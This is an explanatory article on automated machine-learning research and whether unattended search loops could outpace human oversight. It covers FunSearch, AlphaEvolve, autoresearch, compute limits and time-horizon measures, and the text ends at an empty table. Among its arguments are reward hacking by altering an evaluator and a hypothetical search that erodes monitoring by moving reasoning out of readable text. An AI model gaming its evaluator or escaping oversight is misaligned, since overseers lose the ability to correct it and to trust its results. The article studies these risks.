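# Automated machine learning research and whether an unattended search could outpace human oversight

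## What automated machine learning research is, and the argument for worry

Automated machine learning research uses software, now mostly AI agents, to propose, run and judge experiments on how to train AI models. An agent is a language model that acts over many steps with tools such as a code editor and a computing cluster. Typically, the agent edits a training program, runs it, checks the score, keeps the edit if the score improved, and starts again. This cycle is called a search loop, and the test that produces the score is called the evaluator. A loop can run overnight or for weeks.

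AI companies already use agents this way in building their next models. People still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue, according to the *Technical primer* that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in November 2026. The worry is that a search could find improvements faster than people can understand or check them, and that people would lose control over AI development as a result.

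### How a model learns, and what a search can change

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) in a body of text, the training data, from the tokens before it. The architecture is the form of the function, meaning how many layers it has, how they connect, and how information from earlier tokens reaches later ones.

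For every token the model assigns a probability to each possible continuation. If it gave probability *p* to the token that in fact came next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. A model that gave the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69; at one quarter the loss is 1.39. Training lowers the average of this number in small steps, each of which follows a rule whose simplest form is

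new parameters = old parameters − η × gradient

The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise the loss most steeply, so the rule moves the parameters the opposite way. The factor η is the learning rate. A low rate wastes computing time, but if the rate is too high, the model overshoots and the loss can rise sharply. Most training runs raise the rate at the start and lower it towards the end. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Adam, a widely used optimizer, gives each parameter its own step size by keeping running averages of past gradients and of their squares.

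A model could achieve a low loss on its training text by memorising it. Researchers therefore measure validation loss, the same average on text that the model has not trained on, and this is the natural score for an automated search. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), describes pretraining loss as a measure of how well a raw model compresses text, useful for forecasting the model's strength after pretraining. This loss does not depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as honest and harmless assistants. A search that lowers validation loss therefore has not measured any of these skills or behaviours.

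An agent with access to the training code can change almost anything in this recipe, including the mix and order of the data, the architecture, the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule, and the low-level code that runs on the chips. The validation text, the scoring code and the computing budget have to stay fixed, because a search that could alter them could raise its score without training a better model. That is one form of reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. The score can also measure something other than loss, such as speed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test, repeated with each new model, in which Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to speed it up as much as it can without breaking it, which a fixed set of tests confirms.

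### Four activities that people confuse

Tuning is the simplest of them. It searches for better values for the training program's settings, such as the learning rate, the number of layers, and how much text to process per step. The output is a set of numbers, and software could do this long before language models could write code.

A search for new methods edits the program itself. It may produce an update rule that no existing optimizer uses, or a new way to connect layers, neither of which was possible by adjusting the original list of settings. In practice, this is hard to separate cleanly from tuning, since a new rule may help only because it amounts to a different learning rate.

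Automating a whole research project involves more than running a search loop with a fixed score. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into coming up with ideas and ranking them, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. A search loop covers mainly the middle steps, because somebody has already decided what counts as success. Agents did more in a project that Anthropic published in April 2026. Given an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, they proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with one another. They were measured on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed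 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), which ranks research systems from L0 to L4, puts several well-known ones, including The AI Scientist and AI co-scientist, at L2, where AI does substantial work and people keep the authority to verify and accept it.

Recursive self-improvement is AI building more capable AI that is in turn better at building AI. If an agent finds an optimizer that trains a small model with less compute, the agent itself is no better. The recursion begins when a company uses that optimizer to train the next agent, and the next agent does better research because of it.

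Anthropic and AISI reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for a process that needs no people, but other writers use it much more loosely. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) applies it to any AI system that helps modify itself, keeps the change and uses the revised version afterwards, so an agent that edits its own instructions could qualify. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) examined 114 studies that had built and tested some improvement loop, and researchers in 90 of them called their own system recursive self-improvement. A headline that uses the term may therefore refer to anything from an AI that edits its own prompt to one that designs its successor.

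### Degrees of automation, and where people stand in the loop

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, offers a finer measure in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). The paper splits the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. Later papers, such as *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), label the levels AL0 to AL5.

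| Level | Division of labour on a task |
|---|---|
| AL0 | AI plays no part. |
| AL1 | AI is handy now and then, for a lookup or for polishing text. The work goes on as before. |
| AL2 | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task. A person drives most of it and reviews everything. |
| AL3 | AI does large pieces under close direction. A person makes the decisions and joins the pieces. |
| AL4 | AI completes most of the task from a general request. A person supervises, corrects and approves. |
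| AL5 | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. |

The ratings are subjective, as Epoch AI concedes, and they apply to individual tasks, not to a company as a whole. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open model for mathematics and web search, rates its own development on a similar scale. Running experiments and deploying the model reached level 4, where AI plans and iterates by itself within goals that people set. Designing architectures and learning algorithms, which a search for new methods would have to do, was at level 2.

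The scale also doesn't specify when the person checks the work. Supervision at AL4 could mean a glance every ten minutes or one reading of the results after three weeks. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, is more useful for this because it sorts the literature by who validates an improvement. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, an automatic signal such as a test suite scores the changes, while people audit the outcomes and decide what goes into use. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements without human review.

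Chen and colleagues also sort the papers by what gets better. A system's behaviour while in use improves in 393 papers, its parameters through further training in 340, the evaluator in 318, and the research process itself in 139. The remaining 60 deal with theory, limits and safety. Nearly all of this work has a human on the loop and is what they call bounded, meaning that the system improves against a fixed, external evaluator. Open-ended self-improvement also changes the criteria of improvement. They consider the safety stakes highest in this category, where closed loops rewrite their own evaluators, but they found few examples. The survey is a sample and can include only what AI companies choose to publish, so it may miss the most advanced practice.

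A search that runs overnight against a fixed validation loss, with a researcher who reviews the result in the morning, is bounded and has a human on the loop. If the changes go straight into the next model without that review, the loop is closed. An awkward case between the two is a researcher who cannot tell whether the result is sound but approves it anyway, which leaves a human on the loop in name only.

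### From Good's essay to the warnings of 2026

The mathematician I. J. Good set out the classic version of this worry in an essay published in 1965. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could do the same. Good predicted that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and "the intelligence of man would be left far behind", a line quoted in *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026). Good also wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition that later retellings often drop.

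Good starts his argument with a machine that is already better than humans at everything. He assumes that better designs remain to be found, and he doesn't say how long each round of improvement would take. For decades nobody could test any of this. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself once it has proved the rewrite worthwhile, was a theoretical design.

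The modern version of the argument starts with a more limited system, AI that is good at the particular work of improving AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in October 2025 that self-improving AI had not arrived, but that "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy" had. By the middle of 2026 Anthropic was saying that full recursive self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable, but could arrive sooner than most institutions are ready for. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter claiming, in the think tank IFP's summary, that the companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that the option to "pace" it is a good way to address them.

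In September OpenAI warned that people could end up "unable to provide oversight on research processes they no longer understand", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council that AI might advance too quickly for anyone to keep track of it or step in. Pistillo and colleagues cite both warnings. The same month, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that the public should be able to see how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and where the computing power goes. In December Kaplan wrote that, given the uncertainties about alignment (whether AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend), "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight".

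These statements come from firms that are building the thing they warn about. OpenAI has announced the goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Outsiders have little independent evidence to check such statements against because, as Toner and colleagues complain, almost all the data comes from patchy, voluntary releases. Their report records a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, held in July 2025 with company researchers, officials and academics. Some observers see the early stages of Good's feedback loop in today's practice, while others think it is about as momentous as the move from paper to spreadsheets. The participants with strong views fell into two camps, one expecting rapid progress to very advanced systems and the other expecting slower progress and an early plateau. Toner and colleagues doubt that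 new data alone would settle the matter, because each camp interprets the data through different assumptions about how AI research works. Still, there was broad agreement that an explosion is possible and warrants preparation now.

### The argument in five premises

Put in terms of a search loop, the worry comes apart into five claims.

1. *A search can run for long periods without people.* This supplies the setting. During an unattended run nobody inspects, corrects or approves anything before the end, so mistakes and discoveries both pile up unseen. How long a search runs is a different quantity from an AI's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that it completes at a given success rate. A loop of five-minute experiments can run for a month. If it finds nothing in that month, nobody need worry.

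2. *It finds real improvements.* Now the search has effects outside its own log, because a company has a reason to adopt what it produced. "Real" rules out reward hacking and lucky measurements. It also requires transfer, meaning that an improvement found on a small model or one test still helps on a larger model or another test. The method from the April experiment on weak supervisors did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models, as Anthropic acknowledges.

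3. *Improvements speed up later ones, so change comes fast.* This adds pace. Without it, a successful search yields steady progress, and a company might keep up by hiring more reviewers. Chan and colleagues describe the mechanism: AI systems produce software improvements, these lead to more capable AI systems, and those produce further improvements, with many copies at work in parallel around the clock. Suppose the first improvement takes ten days and each one shortens the wait for the next by a tenth. Ten improvements then take 65 days instead of 100, and the next ten take only 23. Continued without limit, the sum would fit every later improvement in before day 100. No laboratory could do that, since every experiment needs some minimum time on the chips, and how much experiment compute is available therefore matters a great deal to this premise.

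4. *People cannot follow what it finds.* Fast change that people understand is still change they can steer. A discovery may be hard in itself; Chan and colleagues give the example of results that rest on novel mathematics. Or each result may be easy and the quantity overwhelming. They also point to a slower route, in which researchers who no longer do hands-on work lose the detailed knowledge of their own systems that they would need to spot an error.

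5. *Checks then fail, and people lose control.* Only here does the argument reach harm. People control many things they cannot follow in detail: programmers rarely read the machine code that their compilers produce, and the programs mostly behave as intended. Something more has to go wrong. The tests miss a fault, or the people responsible can no longer stop or reverse a change in time.

The last step depends on the oversight gap, which is the oversight that the research process needs minus the oversight it gets. Chan and colleagues define oversight of AI research as understanding the process and exercising informed control over it. Automation can widen the gap by creating more output to review and giving each decision larger consequences, while leaving fewer people, with less practice, to do the overseeing. It can also narrow the gap, because agents leave far more complete records than human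 researchers do and can be monitored continuously, and AI tools can help with the reviewing. Faster research alone therefore does not determine whether the gap widens or narrows.

The premises also don't form a strict chain. People might fail to follow a search that improves slowly if its results are strange enough, and they might still understand one that improves quickly. But speed and opacity make each other worse, because people need time to understand something unfamiliar. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* makes a related argument that the volume of output, the difficulty of supervision and the speed of progress could lead to a loss of control. It adds to the five premises the claim that automation is likely to accelerate research on capabilities, including dangerous ones, much more than research on alignment.

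An automated search could weaken human oversight even if no AI system has bad intentions. Suppose a search scores changes only by validation loss and finds an architecture that does more of its reasoning in internal numbers and less in readable text. The loop keeps the change because the loss falls, but the people who monitored the model by reading that text lose their means of doing so. No one chose that outcome, because the score did not include the effect on monitoring. AI systems that pursue their own goals would make matters worse. Several participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe stressed that possibility, which the report treats as the more speculative one.

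The risk does not require full automation either. Pistillo and colleagues hold that it does not depend on recursive self-improvement. Herb Scribner's explainer for the news site Axios, *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (2026), likewise attributes the danger to the lack of human control and not to the threshold itself. People could keep every task at AL4 or below by choosing the goals, approving each release and retaining the authority to halt a run, and still approve changes they could not judge. Anthropic reports an early form of this problem in its own work, where agents now write code so quickly that human review has become a bottleneck.

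## How an automated search for training methods works

An unattended search is a short program wrapped around a language model. Published systems share nearly all of its parts. They differ mainly in what the model may edit, how long each trial takes, and which earlier attempt the next one starts from. In outline, for a score where higher is better:

```
history = { starting program and its score }

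repeat until the stopping rule applies:
    parent  = select(history)             # selection rule
    change  = propose(parent, history)    # proposer, reading the memory
    program = apply(change, parent)       # only inside the editable code
    result  = run(program, time limit)    # experiment
    score   = evaluate(result)            # evaluator
    add program and score to history      # memory

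return the program with the highest score
```

The search can change only the editable code, which can be a list of settings, a single function or a whole training script. The proposer suggests the next change, the experiment trains a model with it, and the evaluator scores the outcome. The selection rule picks the program to build on next. The stopping rule ends the loop when time or money runs out, scores stop rising, or the search reaches a target.

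Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, treat the search as a growing graph in which each program is a point and each change is an arrow from the old program to the new one. Their proposer is a set of operators, each a standing request to a language model: "draft" for a first solution, "debug" for a repair, "improve" for one measurable change, and "crossover" for a combination of two existing programs. The score in their experiments is an average over five rounds of training, each of which holds back a different fifth of the data for testing. This score only estimates performance on data the agent never sees, which is what the researchers care about.

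Memory also has to be designed, because a language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. AIDE, an existing agent, adds a summary of all earlier attempts to each request. When Toledo and colleagues switched this memory off, the results barely changed. In their own version, a request for an improvement includes only the earlier changes to the same parent, to encourage variety. A request for a repair includes the whole chain of previous repairs, so that the model does not keep undoing and redoing the same fix.

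### Which program to build on

A greedy search always builds on the best program found so far. It wastes no trials on weaker programs, but it can get stuck if every small change to the best program makes it worse. Three more edits to a weaker program might have produced a better one, but a greedy search never tries them.

Tree search keeps several lines of development open. In the version that Toledo and colleagues tested, Monte Carlo tree search, each program *v* with parent *u* has the value

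Q(v) + c × √( ln N(u) / N(v) )

Here Q(v) is the average score along the branch that starts at *v*, N counts how often the search has visited a program, and c sets the weight given to rarely visited branches. Suppose the search has visited a parent 20 times. Its first child averages 0.80 after 15 visits, and its second averages 0.74 after five. With c = 0.25 their values are 0.91 and 0.93, so the search picks the second child, which has a lower average but fewer visits. With c = 0 it would pick the first.

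Evolutionary search keeps a fixed number of programs. It picks parents from them at random, with chances proportional to their scores, so a program scoring 0.8 is twice as likely to be picked as one scoring 0.4. It then alters one parent or combines two, and the new programs replace the lowest-scoring ones.

Toledo and colleagues compared these rules on MLE-bench, a set of 75 past contests from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best model for a dataset. An agent earns a medal if its result passes that contest's threshold. They used 22 of the contests and gave each agent 24 hours on one GPU, the type of chip used to train most AI models. The best combination raised the share of attempts that won a medal from 39.6% to 47.7%.

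Most of that gain came from better operators rather than the selection rule. With AIDE's original operators, tree search and evolutionary search did no better than greedy search. When the researchers kept greedy selection and improved only the operators, the medal rate rose from 39.8% to 45.5%, and switching to tree search then added about two points. The computing set-up had an even larger effect. AIDE with one of OpenAI's models won medals in 35.2% of attempts in its original published test and in 45.9% when Toledo and colleagues ran it on their own infrastructure. The ranking also depended on how long the agents had run. All of them were about level after ten hours, and clear differences appeared only after 19.

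Medal rates have risen since. *ScienceFlow* (2026) cites an agent that reached 65.3% on MLE-bench in half the standard time.

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) controlled the comparison more tightly. Six agents attempted 18 research tasks three times each, with the same language model, the same code editor and 100 experiments per attempt. Agents were scored on their average improvement over the starting code, as a fraction of the metric's full range. The AI Scientist v2, which used the most elaborate tree search, scored 0.193, and Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, a plain greedy loop, scored 0.192. OpenEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system, scored 0.151. The tree-search agent from Toledo and colleagues' study came last. To make the test fair, Zou and colleagues removed every agent's own code editor and auxiliary systems, and they concede that the scores may therefore understate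 what each agent can do in its original form.

The top agents nearly tied overall, but scores differed widely on individual tasks. On a task about privacy leaks, the greedy agent scored 0.575 and the evolutionary one 0.032. On a task about learning image features without labels, the greedy agent scored 0.003 and The AI Scientist v2 scored 0.113. Zou and colleagues think this is because a greedy search improves quickly where many small edits help and stalls where few do. They tested the idea with an agent that starts greedily and branches out once progress stops. It averaged 0.208, a small lead given how much results vary between tasks, but in the predicted direction. If they are right, a simple greedy loop should do well on code with many small flaws and worse on a recipe that experts have tuned for years.

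### From random mutation to language models

The proposer has changed more than any other part of the loop. In neural architecture search, which became popular in the late 2010s, software assembled networks from layers that experts had designed, but it could not invent new kinds of layer or change the learning method. Other projects searched for a better update rule or way to vary the training data, and kept the rest fixed. Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) point out in *AutoML-Zero* that researchers had filled these search spaces with good designs, so picking at random often worked almost as well as a sophisticated search.

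AutoML-Zero built whole learning algorithms from 65 basic operations instead of using parts designed by people. Most of the operations were school mathematics, such as multiplying a vector by a number. Each algorithm had three functions, one to set up the memory, one to predict and one to learn, and all three started empty. The search kept a population of between 100 and 1,000 programs per processor. In each cycle, it drew ten programs at random, copied the best of them, usually made a random change to the copy, and deleted the oldest program.

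Good algorithms are rare in such a space, as few as one in a trillion even for a trivial task. Because its tasks were tiny, the system could test up to 10,000 candidates per second on each processor core. At that rate, a thousand cores can test about four trillion candidates in five days, enough for random search to find perhaps four good ones. Evolutionary search did much better by building on partial successes. It rediscovered small neural networks trained by backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients, and then found algorithms that beat them. People already used some of its tricks, such as averaging the parameters over the course of training.

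But the mutations were random edits, made without any information about why a program works, and most such edits break it. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that replaced these mutations with a language model trained on a large body of existing code. Each request contains two earlier programs in order of score, and the model writes the next in the series. The search keeps separate populations of programs, called islands. It regularly wipes out the worse half of the islands and restarts each with a copy of a good program from a surviving island. The researchers tested FunSearch on the cap set problem, which asks how many points one can choose from a grid without any three lying on a line. With about a million samples from the model, it found a set of 512 points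 in eight dimensions, larger than any known before.

Its successor, AlphaEvolve, can work on the code that trains AI models. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) used it to speed up a kernel, a low-level routine that runs directly on the chip. This kernel multiplies matrices during the training of Google's Gemini models. AlphaEvolve changed only how the kernel cuts large matrices into blocks, so it could affect the speed but not the mathematical operation. The researchers collected matrix sizes from real use, gave half to the search and kept half for testing. The kernel became 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The search took days, while engineers had needed months for this kind of work. Gemini models also proposed the changes, so this is a small case of AI speeding up its own training. Google Cloud now offers AlphaEvolve to outside businesses.

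| Search | Proposer | What it could alter | What it could not alter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural architecture search | Random choice, evolution or a trained controller | The number, type and connection of ready-made layers | The layers themselves, the learning method, the evaluator |
| AutoML-Zero | Random mutation with evolution | Every instruction in a small learning algorithm | The list of operations, the three-function frame, the test tasks |
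| FunSearch | A language model with fixed parameters | One function, up to about 20 lines | The surrounding program, the evaluator, the model |
| AlphaEvolve | Several language models | Marked blocks across whole files, up to hundreds of lines, and some of the wording of its own requests | Unmarked code and the evaluation function that the user supplies |

Better proposers need fewer trials, so each trial can use much more computing. FunSearch used millions of samples from its language model, while thousands are enough for AlphaEvolve, though this comparison is rough because the problems differ. FunSearch needed a test that finished within about 20 minutes on one ordinary processor, whereas AlphaEvolve can use around 100 hours of computing on a single candidate. Novikov and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve performs better as the underlying language model improves, so a company that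 trains a stronger model gets a stronger proposer without redesigning the search.

### A worked example: Karpathy's autoresearch

Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and a former director of AI at Tesla, released autoresearch in March 2026. It lets a coding agent improve the training program of a small language model on a single GPU. The default model has about 50 million parameters, according to the website VibeCodeHQ.

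The search relies mainly on three files. The first, prepare.py, contains the data loading, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and the scoring code, and neither the agent nor the user is supposed to change it. The agent may change anything in train.py, which defines the model, the optimizer and the training loop. The human edits program.md, a page of instructions in plain English. Fortune (2026) reports that the analyst Janakiram MSV gave the name "the Karpathy Loop" to this combination of one file to edit, one metric to improve and a fixed time limit for each experiment.

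In each cycle, the agent reads the current code and chooses a change to try, such as a different learning rate or an extra connection between layers. It edits train.py and saves the new version with git, a tool that records every version of a program. Training then runs for exactly five minutes, excluding start-up and compilation. If the score improves, the agent keeps the edit and builds on it in the next cycle. Otherwise, it restores the previous version. If the program crashes, the agent tries to repair it or moves on to another idea. It logs the outcome in every case and starts again. This is a simple form of greedy search, in which the agent builds on only the best version found so far.

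The score is validation loss in different units, called bits per byte:

bits per byte = −(sum of log₂ p over all tokens) / (length of the text in bytes)

Suppose the average loss is 3.0 per token and the average token is four bytes long. Dividing 3.0 by ln 2, which is about 0.69, gives 4.3 bits per token, and dividing that by four gives about 1.1 bits per byte. Converting to bits per byte matters when comparing models that split text differently. A model that reads longer tokens has fewer but harder predictions to make, so its loss per token is higher even if it predicts the text equally well.

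Karpathy instructs the agent not to stop and ask whether to continue, because the user may be asleep. He also instructs it to weigh each gain against the complexity it adds. An improvement of 0.001 is probably not worth twenty lines of awkward code, but it is worth keeping if it came from deleting code. The score does not include this preference, so the user has to trust the agent to apply it.

Each experiment takes five minutes, so the loop can run 12 in an hour and 96 in an eight-hour night, or slightly fewer with start-up time. The newsletter writer adlrocha reports in *Auto-research* that the accumulated changes sped up nanochat, Karpathy's larger project for training small language models. The time needed to match GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours on eight GPUs. One change added regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme parameter values, to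 a part of the model where the programmers had overlooked it.

Fortune reports that some critics said Karpathy had done little new. The selection rule is very simple, but the agent rewrites the program as well as tuning its settings.

Karpathy called the project "part code, part sci-fi" in the announcement that Garry's List quotes. The fiction is a mock history at the top of the README, which Reliable Data Engineering reprinted. In it, swarms of agents have rewritten the code until it has "grown beyond human comprehension". The real output is much easier to follow. In the morning, the user can read a list of edits to one file, with a score beside each.

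Jain, Yadav and Kotian (2026), in *AutoResearch-RL*, describe a version in which reinforcement learning adjusts the language model after each trial, making it more likely to suggest the kinds of edit that have worked. Every 30 seconds during a trial, the software also predicts the final score by fitting the curve a × t^(−b) + c to the loss so far, where t is the time elapsed. It stops the trial if the prediction is clearly worse than the best result on record.

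If a fraction p of trials stop early, after an average fraction μ of their full time, the average trial takes 1 − p(1 − μ) of the full time. Jain and colleagues put p at 0.55 and μ at 0.38, so the average is 0.66 and the same hardware should complete about 1.5 times as many trials. They report 1.35 times, but their results list 101 trials overnight, compared with 88 for an ordinary greedy agent, and their abstract mentions about 300. They also say they retrained Claude Sonnet 4, a model whose parameters Anthropic has never released. For these reasons, their measurements are weak evidence. They report that the score (lower is better) fell from 2.847 to 2.681 after 101 trials and to 2.608 after 2,147 trials in a week, so the reported gain from the first night was more than twice that of the next six days.

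Jain and colleagues also prove that the best score on record never gets worse, and they conclude that the loop can safely run forever. The proof is correct but nearly trivial, because any search that remembers its best result has this property. It also doesn't show that the loop is safe, because the score does not measure safety.

### Why large models allow few trials

The number of trials that a search can afford is

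experiments = total compute / compute per experiment

A GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour. An autoresearch trial takes a twelfth of a GPU-hour, so one GPU can run 96 trials in an eight-hour night. A full nanochat run takes 1.80 hours on eight GPUs, or 14.4 GPU-hours, which is about 173 times as much as a trial and more than one GPU can complete in that night.

Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Larger models usually train on more text, so the compute per trial rises steeply with model size. A model with 5 billion parameters is 100 times the size of autoresearch's default and still small by commercial standards. If it also trains on 100 times as much text, each trial takes 10,000 times as much compute, or about 833 GPU-hours. The table shows how many complete trials fit into three budgets, assuming every GPU is always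 busy and equally fast.

| Trial | One GPU for a night | Eight GPUs for a week | 1,000 GPUs for a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute run, 50 million parameters | 96 | 16,128 | 2,016,000 |
| Full nanochat run | 0 | 93 | 11,666 |
| 5 billion parameters, 100 times the text | 0 | 1 | 201 |

Extra GPUs help some kinds of search more than others. In a greedy loop, each edit starts from the result of the last one, so the trials must run one after another. If a trial takes a day, a three-week search can make at most 21 successive changes, however many chips the company owns. Extra GPUs can shorten a trial, up to a point, by sharing its work, or they can test alternatives in parallel, which suits tree and evolutionary search better than a greedy loop. Novikov and colleagues similarly observe that slow evaluations limit how many successive mutations AlphaEvolve can apply.

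The usual solution is to use little compute on most candidates. AlphaEvolve can test programs on a small scale first and send only the promising ones to harder tests that use more compute. AutoML-Zero reduced each image from 3,072 numbers to between 8 and 256. Early stopping works on the same principle. These shortcuts assume that a test using little compute ranks candidates in roughly the same order as one using more. Where that assumption is wrong, the search discards good ideas and keeps poor ones, and experiment compute limits the search much more tightly than the count of small trials suggests.

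### What people still decide

Novikov and colleagues write that a human defines "What?" and AlphaEvolve figures out "How?". The human's part includes the goal, the evaluator, the starting program and the budget. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applies AlphaEvolve to a wide range of mathematical problems, also says that the user typically provides the evaluator.

Getting these choices right can take repeated attempts. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months refining their goals while using AlphaEvolve for mathematics. They often discovered a constraint only when a run produced something that met the stated goal but was not a valid solution. They then revised the specification and ran the search again. People who work this way steer the search between runs. Long unattended runs therefore give them fewer chances to intervene.

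The limit on training time also affects what the search finds. Jain and colleagues argue that equal training time makes any two programs comparable, so that a better score reflects a difference in capability. That holds only for the chosen time and hardware. A five-minute limit favours methods that learn fast at the start, and the loop will discard a method that starts slowly but would score better after five hours. Whoever sets the limit therefore rules out some discoveries, probably without knowing which.

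People can delegate parts of these decisions. AlphaEvolve can use a language model to grade qualities that are hard to write into a scoring function, such as a program's simplicity. It can also have the model suggest instructions for its own future prompts, which improved results when Novikov and colleagues tested it on matrix multiplication. Users still choose whether to turn these features on, but they no longer write every criterion or instruction that guides the search.

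After the run, someone has to decide whether to use the result. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Engineers tested it on recent workloads that the search had not seen, then deployed it across the data centres, where it recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing capacity that would otherwise go unused. They preferred AlphaEvolve to deep reinforcement learning, which would have produced a neural network rather than a formula, partly because AlphaEvolve performed better and partly because people could read and debug its code and predict what the code would do.

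## How long a search can run unattended and keep improving

A run is unattended only if nobody inspects, corrects or approves anything before it ends. In practice, people often fill some of these roles but not others. A researcher who reads the log every morning but leaves the code alone is inspecting without correcting. One who restarts a crashed program is correcting a fault, perhaps without inspecting any results. If software automatically adopts every new best program, nobody approves the changes, even if people are watching. A second language model that audits the search every hour makes the run attended only if its alarms reach a person who can act on them.

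A search's running time is how long the program runs, and anyone who can pay for the chips can extend it. Its productive time is how long it keeps finding improvements. A search that starts on Monday morning, makes its last improvement that evening and keeps testing until Friday has run for five days but been productive for one. The worry that an unattended search could outpace human oversight depends on its productive time being long.

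### Why the time horizon does not measure this

The time horizon sounds like a measure of how long an AI can work alone, but it measures the difficulty of the tasks that the AI can complete, in human working time. The standard figures, usually for a 50% success rate, come from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that this evaluation nonprofit updates as new models appear. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve of roughly this form:

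P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the time horizon, and k sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that probability is one half. If k is 1, an agent with a ten-hour horizon should complete a third of 20-hour tasks and two thirds of five-hour ones. The formula does not include the agent's own working time. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's Joel Becker said in a talk, *Long Tasks and Experienced Open Source Dev Productivity* (2025), that successful agents tend to succeed fairly early in a run.

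METR also doesn't count work that splits into independent pieces as one long task, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Much of a search loop is similar. Each cycle of Karpathy's autoresearch requires one edit, and the saved code and log carry the result forward, so a model with a one-hour time horizon could keep the loop going for months. A longer horizon may still help it stay productive, because the agent has to connect results from many cycles to notice that a line of work is exhausted or that an old failure is worth retrying. But nobody can work out from the horizon how long the search will stay productive.

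Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In February, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours.

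These numbers are imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, and explains that it was so wide because the model could do nearly all the tasks and the human times for many of the longest ones were guesses. In May METR warned that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours with those tasks, and the November update added much longer ones. The difficulty of a tenfold increase also depends on the starting point. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

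### Prime Intellect's speedrun experiment

How long a search stays productive has to be measured directly, by leaving agents alone and recording when the gains stop. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published by the AI company Prime Intellect in August 2026, describes 153 autonomous runs by 18 models on a contest called the nanoGPT optimizer speedrun. Competitors train a language model with 124 million parameters and try to reach a validation loss of 3.28 in as few steps (parameter updates) as possible. The rules fix the architecture and the training text, and let competitors change only the optimizer, the schedules for settings such as the learning rate, the initialization (the parameters' values before training), and a few related settings.

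Each agent had eight GPUs and no internet access. It received the training script, a rulebook, and an instruction to "never stop, never ask for input". A script that the agent could not alter accepted a record only if eight training runs of the recipe had an average loss below 3.27859. The margin below 3.28 reduces the chance of passing by luck to about one in a thousand.

The agents started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, 690 more than the best human claim of 2,600. After 8.7 days and 811 experiments, Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps, 564 fewer than the starting recipe, which closed 81.7% of the gap. Prime Intellect's results table, *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, lists Fable 5's best recipe after 24 hours at 3,010 steps. Almost half of the reduction, 280 steps, therefore came on the first day. The other 284 steps took 7.7 days, or about 37 a day.

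| Model | Experiments | Days | Steps needed after 24 hours | Steps needed at the end | Share of human gap closed | Share of own gain made on day one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
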